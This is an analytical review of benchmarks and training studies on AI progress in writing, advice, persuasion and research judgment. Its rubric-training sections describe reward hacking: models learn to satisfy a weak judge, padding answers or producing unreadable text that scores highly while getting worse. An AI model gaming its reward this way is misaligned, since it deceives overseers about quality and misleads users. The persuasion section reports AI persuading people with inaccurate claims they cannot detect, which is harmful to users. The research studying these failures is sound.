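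Public voting provides a much longer record. In November 2026, the creative-writing board of Arena (2026), formerly Chatbot Arena, covered 425 models, from early chatbots such as Vicuna to Claude Fable 5.2. Gemini 4 Argon scored 1521 points and Gemini 3 Pro scored 1484, a gap that implies Gemini 4 Argon would win 55% of comparisons between the two. The top score on the board had risen by a similar amount since March, from 1487 to 1525, although the March leader's score was based on only 1,144 votes and had a margin of error of 18 points. Companies have also been able to test several unreleased versions on the site and publish only the best result, so luck may explain some of the rise in the top score.

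The leaderboard suggests that the flat results from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4 are partly specific to OpenAI. No OpenAI model was among the top 15 in November, and voters still ranked GPT-4.5, a preview from February 2025, above GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Anthropic's and Google's newest models ranked above their predecessors. This difference fits Altman's admission that OpenAI had put its effort elsewhere. The difficulty of checking prose explains it less well, because that difficulty is the same for every company.

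Surge AI's expert judges see larger differences between models than the public does. Claude Fable 5 leads Gemini 3 Pro by 17 points in Arena's public vote and by 64 on Hemingway-bench, which the experts judge. Its lead over Claude Opus 4.6 is 3 points on Arena and 72 on Hemingway-bench, and its lead over DeepSeek-V4-Pro is 55 and 118. Hurried voters who miss real improvements would produce this pattern, so Arena's scores probably understate progress in writing. The two leaderboards also use different prompts and sometimes different model settings, which may explain some of the difference.

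Neither board includes texts by people, so a rising score doesn't show how close models are to good human writers. Lawrence's contests include human texts, but they are different each time. A better test would have the same expert readers compare writing from several generations of models with a fixed set of human texts, and none of these projects has done that.

### How the request changes the writing

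Human judges can only assess the text they are shown, and a different prompt might have produced better writing. The journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted in Mowshowitz's Thanksgiving newsletter, has tried to get models to write detective fiction in the style of the genre's Golden Age, between the world wars. Piper chose an obscure novel that the models could not recite, gave them the text leading up to a scene, and told them to predict what came next. Piper thinks the models wrote better this way because an instruction to write brings out their usual showy prose.

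Piper's observation fits the fine-tuning experiment, where GPT-4o also wrote better once training had broken its usual habits. However, Piper's models had pages of a real novel to continue, and that alone may explain the better prose. Examples alone were not enough for the prompted models in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study, which received 20 excerpts and still lost to the trained writers, but those models were much older. Giving a model the same pages twice, and asking it once to predict the continuation and once to write it, would isolate the effect of the instruction. Piper's observation is also informal, with no scores from other readers.

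Piper and others also disagree about which model writes best. In the same exchange, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks called Google's Gemini 4 Neon great at writing, while Piper found OpenAI's Astra by far the best on the writing tasks. Arena's voters ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first and Neon fifth. Some of this disagreement is taste, but people also ask for different things in different ways. The best model for continuing a 1930s mystery may not be the best for a short poem.

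Elicitation matters even more for comparing progress in writing with progress in coding. A coding agent can spend hours running its program, reading the errors and trying again, and testers build elaborate set-ups to help it. Writing tests usually request and score a single answer. In Interconnects' *I wrote an AI textbook*, AI researcher Nathan Lambert gives the example of asking Claude Fable 5 for "a great poem about a goldfish". The model produced one quickly, and when Lambert asked how, it replied that it had made a minimal plan and then written the poem without redrafting. Models don't always describe their own workings accurately, but the speed of the reply supports this account. If newer models benefit more from extra time, tests that don't use it will understate how much AI writing has improved.

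Lambert thinks that heavier prompting, longer work and feedback from other models would improve the results, though not dramatically. A trial that Ferstler and colleagues ran while preparing their translation study provides some evidence for this. They tested five set-ups on 16 other books. The simplest translated the whole excerpt and then edited it, while the most elaborate had two AI agents translate the text and review and revise each other's work. Six raters chose their favorite version for each book. The agents' version won 5 of the 16 choices and the others won 4, 3, 3 and 1, so the most elaborate set-up was hardly better than most of the simpler ones. Readers in the main study still preferred the human translations to the agents' work. Because all five set-ups included some editing, the trial doesn't show how much they improve on a single draft.

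### One author's experience with a whole book

Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, offers evidence on how models help revise a long manuscript, which short reading tests leave out. Lambert used models throughout to format equations, draw diagrams, keep two versions of the text in sync and suggest changes in response to an editor's comments. GPT-5.5 Pro found subtle typos across a manuscript of 200 to 300 pages, while Claude models were better editors, with more taste and a better grasp of the book's purpose. A few of the AI's sentences were good enough to keep, but they make up well under 1% of the book.

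Interconnects describes AI drafts of whole chapters as having confusing wording, muddled organization and random conceptual errors. According to Lambert, a model can check or write a single sentence, equation or figure, but is poor at going back over the pieces and fitting them together as the text grows, so small faults accumulate. The less consistent quality of Ferstler and colleagues' AI translations suggests a similar problem, even though their models had a finished novel to follow.

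Lambert had expected far more progress since starting the book in 2024, and half feared that publishing a textbook in 2026 would look foolish. In the same period, models went from adequate to superhuman at mathematics and coding. Lambert recalls that errors used to pile up in those fields in the same way, and credits RLVR with greatly reducing them. On this account, writing lags because it is hard and developers lack good training data for it, not simply because they neglect it. This is close to the common-cause explanation.

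This is one expert's recollection about one technical book, and Lambert didn't test models from different years on the same chapter. An author who has spent two years on a manuscript may also notice an AI's faults more readily than its improvements. Such impressions can be unreliable. Lambert sees a sign of stagnation in the fact that GPT-4.5 and Kimi K2, two models famous for their writing, are both fairly old, but Surge AI's professional judges ranked Kimi K2 33rd out of 35, far behind its successors. Those judges read relatively short pieces, so both they and Lambert could be right if models have improved at short pieces but not at books. Lambert estimates that AI currently saves 10% to 20% of the effort of writing a textbook, and expects people to do most of the work on the best textbooks for at least another two to five years.

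## Advice and judgment tested against experts and outcomes

Readers can form an opinion of a story as soon as they finish it. Advice takes longer to assess, because its value depends on what happens to the person who follows it. Judgment, meaning the choice of which problem to work on or which plan to back, is even harder to assess, because nobody sees how the rejected option would have turned out. Most tests of advice and judgment therefore use experts' opinions, and only a few measure outcomes.

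### Health advice and physicians' criteria

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, contains 5,000 conversations about health, and the model has to write the next reply in each. OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians from 60 countries, according to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey of medical AI. The physicians wrote a rubric for each conversation. A criterion carries positive points if a good reply should meet it, and negative points if it describes a mistake. A model judge decides which criteria the reply meets, and then

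score = points earned / most points a reply could earn

Suppose a user describes chest pain that spreads to the left arm. The rubric might give 10 points for telling the user to call an ambulance, 5 for asking about other symptoms and 5 for using plain language, and it might subtract 8 for suggesting they wait until morning. A reply that recommends an ambulance in plain language, but also says waiting until morning might be fine, earns 10 + 5 − 8 = 7 points out of 20, or 35%.

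The rubric replaces the difficult question of whether the advice is good with many easier ones, such as whether a reply mentions an ambulance. Answering these takes much less taste than deciding whether a story is moving, so a model judge should make fewer mistakes here than on the writing leaderboards. But a reply gets no credit for anything useful that the physicians left out of the rubric.

*Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* reports that leading models doubled their average HealthBench score within a year. GPT-4.1 nano, a very small newer model, beat the older GPT-4o at a twenty-fifth of the cost. These models were already available when HealthBench came out, so other developers could not have produced the gain by training on its rubrics. OpenAI, however, built both the test and some of the models, and may have trained on similar material. The measurement explanation predicts that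 a sensitive new test will show large gains between existing models, as HealthBench did.

The gain is also large compared with progress in coding. A rise from 30% to 60%, for example, multiplies the odds by 3.5, while the odds of solving a problem in SWE-bench Verified roughly tripled between October 2024 and August 2025. The comparison is loose because a rubric score is a share of points, not a chance of success, but it gives no reason to think that health advice stalled while coding advanced.

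Reliability was worse, with scores falling by about a third when only the worst of several replies to the same question counted. Models also remained unreliable in emergencies and in cases where they should have asked for more information. Ordinary variation could cause a drop that large. If a model's replies to a question average 60 points with a standard deviation of 11, the worst of 16 replies will average about 41. A person who asks once will usually get a reply near the average, but a service that answers millions of questions will give many people replies as bad as the worst of 16.

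A rubric score for an AI's reply also doesn't measure how people use the AI. Patients may leave out the symptom that matters, misread the reply or ignore it. In Dell'Acqua and colleagues' experiment, for example, consultants who used GPT-4 gave more coherent answers to a business problem than those who didn't, but their answers were less often correct.

That experiment had most of what a trial of advice needs: random assignment, a question with a right answer, and separate scores for correctness and presentation. But it tested only one model, from 2023. Repeating it with several generations of models would show whether people who follow newer models' advice do better than people who follow older models' advice, which is the change that matters most to users.

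### Professional work judged by other professionals

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) applies expert marking to a much wider range of work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own work into 1,320 tasks across 44 occupations. A typical task comes with reference files and takes an expert seven hours. The result might be a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a legal document. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared a model's work with a human professional's, without being told which was which.

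The main score is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties. Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest, at 47.6%, and OpenAI's own models had improved at a roughly steady pace since GPT-4o. As with HealthBench, these gains came before the benchmark was public. Experts saw steady progress on work that needs expert grading, which is evidence against the view that models improve only where a machine can mark the work.

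Counting ties in the model's favor makes 47.6% look closer to human quality than it is. If two equally good workers tie in a share t of comparisons and split the rest, each of them wins or ties in

t + (1 − t)/2 = (1 + t)/2

of the comparisons. With ties in 10% of cases, equal quality gives a score of 55%, not 50%.

Much of the shortfall also had little to do with judgment. Experts most often rejected work by Claude, Gemini and Grok because it didn't follow instructions. Gemini and Grok often promised a file but didn't deliver it. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting, and more than half of its PDFs contained stray black squares. When Patwardhan and colleagues prompted GPT-5 to check its work and view its files as images, the share of runs in which it inspected its files rose from 15% to 97%. The squares disappeared, and its win rate rose by 5 percentage points. Some of the apparent weakness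 therefore came from how the model was prompted.

GDPval also leaves out part of what people mean by judgment. Each task states exactly what the client wants and supplies the context, and the benchmark excludes work that depends on conversation or on knowledge that is hard to write down. In practice, a lawyer or accountant has to find out what the client needs before starting. When Patwardhan and colleagues removed some of the context, the models did worse. Mowshowitz complains that OpenAI's newest model has great trouble working out what the user wanted, a step that GDPval's instructions usually make unnecessary.

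Expert marking takes too much time to repeat for every new model. Patwardhan and colleagues collected nine comparisons per task for each model, or 1,980 across the 220 tasks, and a comparison took over an hour on average. If each were done separately, evaluating one model would take one expert about a year of work. They therefore trained an automatic grader, which agreed with human experts 66% of the time, compared with 71% between two experts. OpenAI still recommends human graders, and the automatic grader could still be biased in favor of AI work despite the similar rate of agreement.

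Later users of the tasks have accepted that risk. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which estimates how much economic value AI produces for the energy it uses, has Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite compare each model's work with the expert's. A win or tie earns the full dollar value of the task, and a loss earns nothing. The study sensibly gives the judge a rubric that the tested model does not see, hides which candidate is which, and balances their order. But scores from this judge cannot extend the 2025 record, because any difference from the earlier scores could come from the change of judge.

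### Persuasion as a soft skill with a hard outcome

Persuasion is a soft skill that researchers can test without anyone judging quality, by measuring whether people change their minds or part with money. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people that measured both. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

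AI moved opinion by an average of 13.9 points relative to the control group in the first two experiments. Ordinary people recruited online moved it by 4.7 points, and the top performers from a persuasion tournament moved it by 7.2. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved it by 8.3, although they had chosen the issues and done about eight hours of paid preparation. The researchers then gave the debaters a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. The debaters' average rose to 9.7, but the increase could be due to chance.

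In the last experiment, participants talked to either Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional canvasser from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for Save the Children. They could then give the charity any part of a real £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, people gave 21.3 pence more after talking to the AI and 6.6 pence more after talking to a canvasser. The AI's effect was more than three times as large, but that ratio is much less certain than the 14.7 pence difference. The 95% interval for the canvassers' effect runs from 1.5 to 11.6 pence, so if the difference is held fixed, the ratio could be anywhere from about 2 to 11.

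These results show that a model can beat trained professionals at a task with no answer key, which rules out a general weakness at soft skills. They are weaker evidence about advice, because the AI seems to have won mainly by saying more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and across all the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted most of the differences in persuasive effect.

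A good adviser may instead need to find the one consideration that matters to the person being advised. Persuasion also starts from a fixed conclusion, while an adviser has to work out which conclusion to recommend. Someone deciding whether to take a job could become much more inclined to take it after reading 37 claims in its favor, and still be worse off for taking it.

The participants also had trouble telling true claims from false ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated only 0.05 with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with participants' feeling that they had learned a lot. Users' ratings are therefore a poor way to test advice. If a model became more convincing without becoming more correct, its ratings would rise. A model could also become more correct without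 users noticing, which would help explain why some see no progress.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. But a person who takes a job on an AI's recommendation may be living with that decision long after the AI's argument has stopped persuading them.

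Models are strong at persuasion, but they may no longer be improving at it quickly. In *AI #195*, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks that AI persuasion improved little in 2026, certainly relative to other capabilities. He guesses that models learned the easy tactics early and would need a leap to go further, and that AI companies are trying to avoid stronger persuasion. If so, a skill with a clear outcome measure can still lag in reality because developers do not want it to improve, rather than because it is hard to check.

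### Research judgment and METR's bar

In research, the equivalent of advice is deciding what is worth doing. METR, the nonprofit that estimates the length of tasks that AI models can complete, added tests of this kind in November 2026. The full title of its report, shortened here to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes the claim that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

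In one test, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. It also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 had reached what METR calls "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. In another test, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

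These two findings are compatible if "useful" is a stricter standard than the bar the designs cleared. A borderline design might be coherent and relevant but still take a researcher longer to repair than to replace. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, similarly reports that when models design experiments or propose research ideas, the output often needs major changes before anyone can use it.

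The two findings also concern different questions. Whether any design was useful depends on whether models have reached a fixed level, so it can miss progress below that level. Suppose that designs are marked out of 10 and become useful at 7. If the best model rises from 2 to 6 in a year, the number of useful designs stays at zero, although a graded scale would show a large improvement. Someone who tries each new model on real work, and has to throw the result away each time, is in effect using the same pass mark. This may be one reason why users report stagnation in skills that are improving.

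METR's graded result therefore supports the measurement explanation, while the lack of useful designs confirms that the models are still weak. Neither shows whether judgment is improving more slowly than coding, because no one can convert a move from "clearly below" to "borderline above" into hours, the unit of METR's better-known trend. Verbal grades can also drift as graders' expectations change. Having graders score old and new designs together, without knowing which model produced each, would guard against this.

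Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), another summary of the same article, reports that METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Kapoor, who helped run the open-ended research experiment described earlier, welcomed the new tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

### TASTE and the limits of 92 pairs

Scoring judgment requires a source of right answers. In explaining its TASTE benchmark, Anthropic says that human judgment has to serve as the truth on the tasks that are hardest to verify. The builders therefore looked for cases where people agree, but these turned out to be rare.

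Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for AI safety research in response to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers per question. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before discussion, a researcher's preference between two proposals for the same question matched other researchers' preferences only 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. After discussion, agreement rose to 68% when counting only preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence.

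The final version of TASTE keeps only the clearest cases, pairs of proposals that one confident researcher marked at least two points apart. Other researchers' marks agree with those preferences 77% of the time. On more ordinary choices, the experts' preferences were too inconsistent to mark a model right or wrong.

The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences 60% of the time, and the worst about 41%. With 92 pairs, the standard error for a model that guesses is

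√(0.5 × 0.5 / 92) = 0.052

or 5.2 percentage points, so guessing would produce a score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of cases. Fable 5 is at the upper edge of that range and the other 18 models are inside it. The 95% interval around Fable 5's own score runs from 50% to 70%. The interval for the human figure, which rests on 85 pairs, runs from about 68% to 86%. Treating the two as independent, the human lead of 17 points has a margin of about 13 points either way. The models' deficit is probably real, but it could be as small as 4 points or as large as 30.

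The uncertainty is greater than this because the 92 pairs reuse the same 50 proposals. One proposal can appear in as many as ten pairs, so misjudging it could produce ten wrong answers. Singling out the best model adds more uncertainty, since if 19 models all guessed independently, at least one would reach 60% about two times in five. There is some evidence that Fable 5 did better than chance, because its score rose from 48% to 60% with more reasoning effort, and from 46% to 58% when it marked proposals one at a time, but those tests used the same proposals.

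A benchmark of this size is even worse at measuring progress. Suppose models' true accuracy rose from 50% to 58% in a year, which would close nearly a third of the gap between guessing and the human figure. Comparing one old model with one new one on 92 pairs each would detect the gain only about one time in five. Reducing the margin of error for a single model to 3 points would take about 1,000 independent pairs. Models could therefore have made no progress, or a fair amount, without TASTE showing a clear upward trend.

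Errors in the experts' preferences do not explain the models' low scores. If two experts agree 77% of the time and make their mistakes independently, each is right about 87% of the time. A model that matches their preferences 60% of the time is right about 64% of the time, so the experts' errors make the gap between model and expert look smaller than it is. This calculation assumes that every pair has a right answer. If researchers have different tastes instead, the score measures how closely a model shares the tastes of these ten people.

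Sarah Wang's rerun in November 2026 makes the second reading more plausible. Two newer models scored near chance, and one, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it. Mowshowitz adds that if a shortcut is removed from the benchmark, scores decline over time, especially for OpenAI's models. A model guessing at random would score around 50%. To score reliably lower, it would have to respond to differences between the proposals that matter to the researchers, but in the opposite direction. Mowshowitz suggests that this could reflect a different research philosophy. On 92 pairs, though, any score above about 40% could still be bad luck, and testing more models makes it more likely that one will score below that by chance.

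Both the researchers and Fable 5 may also have worked too quickly. A commenter on Baig and colleagues' LessWrong post estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, which matches the schedule of 90 minutes of reading and 60 minutes of discussion for every 15 proposals. The commenter also objected that Fable 5 wrote very little reasoning and could not search the web. Real decisions about research get more thought, and a longer test might change both scores.

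### Whether models do better on taste that can be scored

In October 2026, Mowshowitz called AIs good at the kind of research taste that people can measure. *TastyBench* tries to measure research taste by having models read summaries of two papers and predict which paper will gather citations faster. The test needs no expert panel, so it is easy to mark and enlarge. Its builders found leading models "quite bad" at it, but they suspect that citations are a flawed stand-in for taste. A paper's citations depend on fashion and its authors' fame as well as its merit, and even an excellent judge might not predict them from a summary.

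The result still matters for the common-cause explanation. An easily obtained score for a skill improves that skill only if developers train on it, and they may not train on citation counts. The claim that models are good at measurable taste fits better where developers have trained on the measurement, and a test that nobody trains on cannot show whether such training would improve judgment in general.

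Comparing the tests in this way also shows that ease of marking is a poor guide to which skills have improved.

| Skill | What decides the score | Effort per check | Change across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health advice | Physicians' rubric, applied by a model | Very little, once the rubric exists | Average score doubled within a year |
| Professional work | Experts in the same occupation | Over an hour | Steady rise from GPT-4o to GPT-5 |
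| Persuasion | Changes in opinion or donations | A conversation of 10 to 14 minutes | Little in 2026, in Mowshowitz's view |
| Designing evaluations | METR's researchers | Expert review | "Clearly below" to "borderline above the bar" in a year |
| Judging research proposals | Researchers' confident preferences | About 10 minutes per proposal | No clear rise |

Professional work improved steadily even though it is the hardest to grade, so the difficulty of checking cannot be all that determines progress. Health advice is easy to grade now, but its scores doubled between models released before the rubric was. Both results favor scarce benchmarks as the explanation for the apparent lag in advice and well-specified work. In research judgment, models do seem to lag behind experts, and TASTE is too small to show whether the gap is shrinking.

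The difference may arise because health advice and professional work reward habits that models pick up from checkable tasks, such as getting facts right and following the request. Research judgment sometimes requires setting the request aside. TASTE instructed both the researchers and the models not to dwell on how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it. But in 42% of comparisons between proposals from the same question, the models' explanations suggested that the question had driven their choice. Hiding the question raised their accuracy by 17 percentage points.

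That would support a version of the common-cause explanation in which training on checkable tasks neglects judgment and also teaches models to answer the question they are given, even when a good researcher might decide it was the wrong question. The evidence for this is slight, however, because only 18 pairs came from the same question, and 17 percentage points of that is about three pairs.

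## Training experiments that give a hard-to-check skill a score

The common-cause explanation predicts that a hard-to-check skill will improve quickly once developers can train on a usable score for it. Since 2025, researchers have tried this with medical advice, stories, academic prose and research plans. Their experiments are a more direct test than leaderboards, because the researchers choose which model is trained on the new score. A higher score alone is weak evidence, so independent judges also have to prefer the new answers, and training on the score has to work better than older training methods.

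### Rubrics as the reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used written criteria to train a model on medical questions. A strong language model read each of about 20,000 questions together with a reference answer, and wrote a list of criteria for that question, 7.5 on average. The model in training, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, then wrote 16 answers to each question. GPT-4o-mini scored the answers against the criteria, and the training made answers like the better-scoring ones more likely. In one version,

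reward = weight of the criteria met / total weight

with a weight of 1 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a known pitfall.

One question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a patient with dangerously acidic blood. A standard formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer is about 150, because correcting the acidity too fast can cause harm. The rubric has two essential criteria (the formula and the safe dose), three important ones, one optional one and one pitfall, for a total weight of 5.3. An answer that used the formula correctly and then recommended all 780 units would score 1.7 out of 5.3, or 32%. It would score 45% if the judge also gave it credit for showing its steps, although that criterion requires the adjusted dose. A one-line answer with the right dose would score 36% at most.

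In Gunjal and colleagues' best version, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall mark. The resulting model scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench than one trained on the judge's marks without a rubric. In a smaller experiment that used part of HealthBench for training, the rubric reward led to a score of 35.9%, compared with 23.9% for marks without a rubric and 20.4% for fine-tuning on expert answers. So the new reward clearly beat an older method, as the common-cause explanation predicts. But in the main test GPT-4o-mini both supplied the rewards and marked the final answers, so the HealthBench gain doesn't show that other judges would prefer those answers. On graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, which need no such judge, a rubric-trained model's advantage was at most 7%.

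### Higher scores and worse answers

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), a later study from the same company, Scale AI, tested whether other judges agreed with the one used in training. The researchers trained a version of the same small model on medical and science questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge in some runs and a stronger model in others. A panel of three leading models checked the results. In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of the newly credited criteria early in training and 65% by the end. With the stronger judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. The most common mistake was to pass a criterion with two parts when the answer met only one, as in the bicarbonate example.

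A stronger judge solved only part of the problem. The panel compared medical answers the model gave before and after it was trained with that judge. When the panel could see the rubric, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions, but without the rubric it preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. On a 7-point scale, the trained model's answers gained about 1.1 points for completeness but lost 0.9 for factual correctness and 2.9 for conciseness. Mahmoud and colleagues think the rubrics were at fault, because 90% of their weight rewarded answers for including something and under 9% for being right or leaving something out.

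The panel consisted of models, and no doctors compared the two sets of answers. But model judges usually prefer longer text, and here they chose the shorter answers, so that bias can't explain the result. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found the same pattern in clinical consultations. Training raised coverage of the rubric's items by five percentage points but cut appropriateness by 28, to less than half its starting level. Two judges from different companies compared the answers without a rubric. Both preferred the untrained model, one in about two-thirds of pairs and the other in nearly all.

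Developers can watch for this during training. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a stronger judge from another model family scores the same answers as the training judge every 20 steps. If the training judge's scores rise while the stronger judge's fall, the model is learning what scores well with the training judge rather than how to give better answers. *Rubric Dropout* argues that a fixed bias in either judge cannot produce this pattern, because it would shift all of that judge's scores by the same amount. But a bias can have a growing effect as the answers change. A judge that penalizes length will give lower scores as a model's answers get longer, even if they are also getting better. The evidence is therefore stronger when several judges with different biases agree that the answers are getting worse.

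### Reward models that learn from people's choices

Writing is harder to break into a checklist, so some developers train a reward model on people's choices between texts. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) did this at Alibaba in *Writing-Zero*, mostly with Chinese texts. They selected about 10,000 pairs of texts, each labeled with the one people preferred. Their reward model, built on Qwen3-32B-Base, wrote principles for judging each pair, critiqued both texts and scored them. It earned a reward when it gave the preferred text the higher score, so a program could check its judgments, though not the quality of the prose.

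The reward model was then used to train a writing model. For each request, the writing model produced a group of texts, and one was chosen at random as a benchmark for the rest. Each text that the reward model rated above the benchmark earned +1, and the others earned −1. Because the benchmark was one of the writing model's own texts, it became harder to beat as the writing improved.

This training raised Qwen3-32B-Base's score on WritingBench, which a model grades, from 6.89 to 8.29 out of 10. Much of that gain may come from learning to follow requests, which the base model had not yet been trained to do. Alibaba's existing writing model, which had learned from examples, already scored 8.56.

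Jia and colleagues also applied the method to that existing model, and its WritingBench score rose only to 8.68. People compared its answers to 166 requests before and after training, and rated the new answer better in 47 cases, the same in 106 and worse in 13. That split is very unlikely to be chance, so readers did notice an improvement. If a tie counts as half a win, the trained model won only 60% of comparisons. People also compared it with a version of the same model trained with a more conventional reward model, and rated it better in 28 cases and worse in 18, which could be chance. The experiment is therefore good evidence that training on people's choices improves writing, but weak evidence that the new method beats older ones.

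In one of Jia and colleagues' comparison runs, a writing model drifted into largely unreadable text that scored 8.87 on WritingBench, the highest mark of any model tested. It was trained with a conventional reward model, which had learned from all 200,000 of the company's preference pairs and agreed with people's choices between creative texts 64.7% of the time, compared with 57.5% for the new reward model. The runs with the two reward models also used different training algorithms, so the reward model may not be the only cause. Still, a judge's accuracy on ordinary texts is a poor guide to how well it will work as a reward, because random mistakes mostly cancel out over thousands of comparisons, while training teaches a model to exploit consistent ones.

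Human readers also preferred the trained models in *Writing-RL* (2025), which trained models to write long texts. Work in 2026 has focused on more specific rewards. *From Coarse to Fine* (2026) trains reward models to detect when a text misses a requirement in the request, and reports that models trained with them write better. *Writer-R1* (2026) collects rubrics for particular writing tasks, and both shows them to the writing model and uses them for the reward.

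### Rubrics learned from expert prose

In *Aligning Autoresearch*, a paper from Meta, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) first showed how badly ordinary AI judges do. They removed a section from published computer-science papers and had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 write replacements. When the same two models compared the replacements with the originals, they preferred the replacements in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases. With an ordinary rubric, they scored the replacement higher every time. The rubric listed the paper's claims and results, so it favored sections that summarized the whole paper and penalized the original for leaving things out.

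They assumed that the expert's text is better and searched for rubrics that score it higher. One model writes a rubric for the missing section, and a judge applies it to the original and to an AI version. Another model uses the cases where the AI version won to revise the instructions for writing rubrics. In a small trial, the originals went from 4.2 points behind to 2.8 points ahead on papers not used in the revisions. The final rubrics rewarded economy and choosing the right details. Li and colleagues then used rubrics of this kind to train Qwen3.5-27B, and did the same with stories and Wikipedia articles. The scores below come from a judge not used in training, and the expert's text always counts as 10.

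| Task | Before training | After training | Blind comparisons won by the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a missing section of a paper | 8.1 | 9.6 | 16 of 18 |
| Continue a story | 2.8 | 8.2 | 19 of 20 |
| Write a section of a Wikipedia article | 2.7 | 4.0 | – |

Li and colleagues produced three sets of rubrics for papers and trained a model on two of them. Its score rose by 3.2 points on the first set but by only 1.2 on the third, which it had not trained on. About a third of the larger gain therefore carried over to new criteria.

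The human preferences are too one-sided to be chance, but the raters were Li and colleagues themselves. They were experts on the papers, having written them, but they had also designed the reward and knew what kind of prose it favored. That could have influenced their ratings even though they didn't know which model wrote which text. They also compared the trained model only with the same model before training. The trained model's story score beat the 6.8 of Claude 5 Opus, the best of the leading models tested, but no readers checked that ranking.

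The objection that this kind of training only pleases the judge holds for the medical checklists, which rewarded models for adding material. But in the experiments on prose, readers preferred the results when the reward came from people's choices or from expert writing, so the objection doesn't hold there. This may be because both of those rewards can favor a text for what it leaves out.

Even so, the gains in prose don't prove that writing lagged because it lacked a score. Expert readers also came to favor GPT-4o's writing after it was fine-tuned on novelists' complete works, without any score for quality. Li and colleagues had 2,290 story passages with the original authors' continuations. Fine-tuning the same model on those continuations, then asking outside readers to compare it with the version trained using a score, would show how much the scoring adds.

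### The same skill with a better or worse check

Another way to test the common-cause explanation is to keep the skill the same and change only how well it is checked. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained the small model Qwen3-8B to write 1,000-word stories, with Claude Opus 4.1 standing in for a human expert. When Opus scored every story during training, the scores it gave rose by 39 points out of 100. When Qwen3-8B scored the stories during training instead, Opus's scores rose by only about 3 points, or 8% as much, before they began to fall. In a second experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 was trained to write experiment plans for AI safety research. Training with a strong judge produced a gain of 18 points, while training with Haiku as its own judge produced about 7 points, or 39% as much.

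Opus supplied both the training reward and the final mark, so the gap between 39 points and 3 exaggerates the value of a good judge, and human readers might see a smaller gain than 39 points. But better prompting didn't raise the story marks at all, so the training did more than bring out an ability that better prompts could have revealed.

The experiment also gives an idea of how much work checking takes. Training directly on the expert's marks took on the order of 100,000 stories. A person who read each in four minutes would need about 6,700 hours, or more than three years of full-time work, while a program can compare 100,000 mathematics answers with an answer key at almost no cost. Ye and Benton reduced the work by using the expert's written comments to teach a cheaper judge. This recovered around 80% of the gain with up to 20 times fewer marked stories, or about two months of reading.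 On these figures, training a model to write well requires a lot of checking, but the amount is feasible.

Li and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison from coding, where programs can be checked by running them. They trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on programming tasks rewritten as conversations with a simulated user. When they selected the training tasks by running code, the share of competition problems the model solved rose from 36.8% to 42.8%. When a model judge helped select the tasks instead, the share fell to 28.0%, lower than before training. A poor check can therefore limit progress even in a skill that models are good at.

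### Whether training in mathematics and coding carries over

If RLVR also improved writing and advice, a lack of scores for those skills would matter less. There is little evidence on this. *R2-Write* (2026) compared reasoning models, such as DeepSeek-R1, with versions that answer without thinking first. Reasoning improved scores on two writing benchmarks, but by much less than on mathematics. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of training from the effect of thinking longer about each answer. One of the two benchmarks was WritingBench, which gave unreadable text a high mark, so the small gains in writing may be due as much to the test as to the models.

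Li and colleagues suspect that the focus on checkable tasks may even make models worse at communicating with users. Their coding experiment tests the related skill of working out what a user wants when the requirements arrive over several messages. They trained one copy of each of two models on coding tasks that stated every requirement at the start, and another copy on tasks that revealed the requirements gradually. Both copies earned rewards for code that passed tests.

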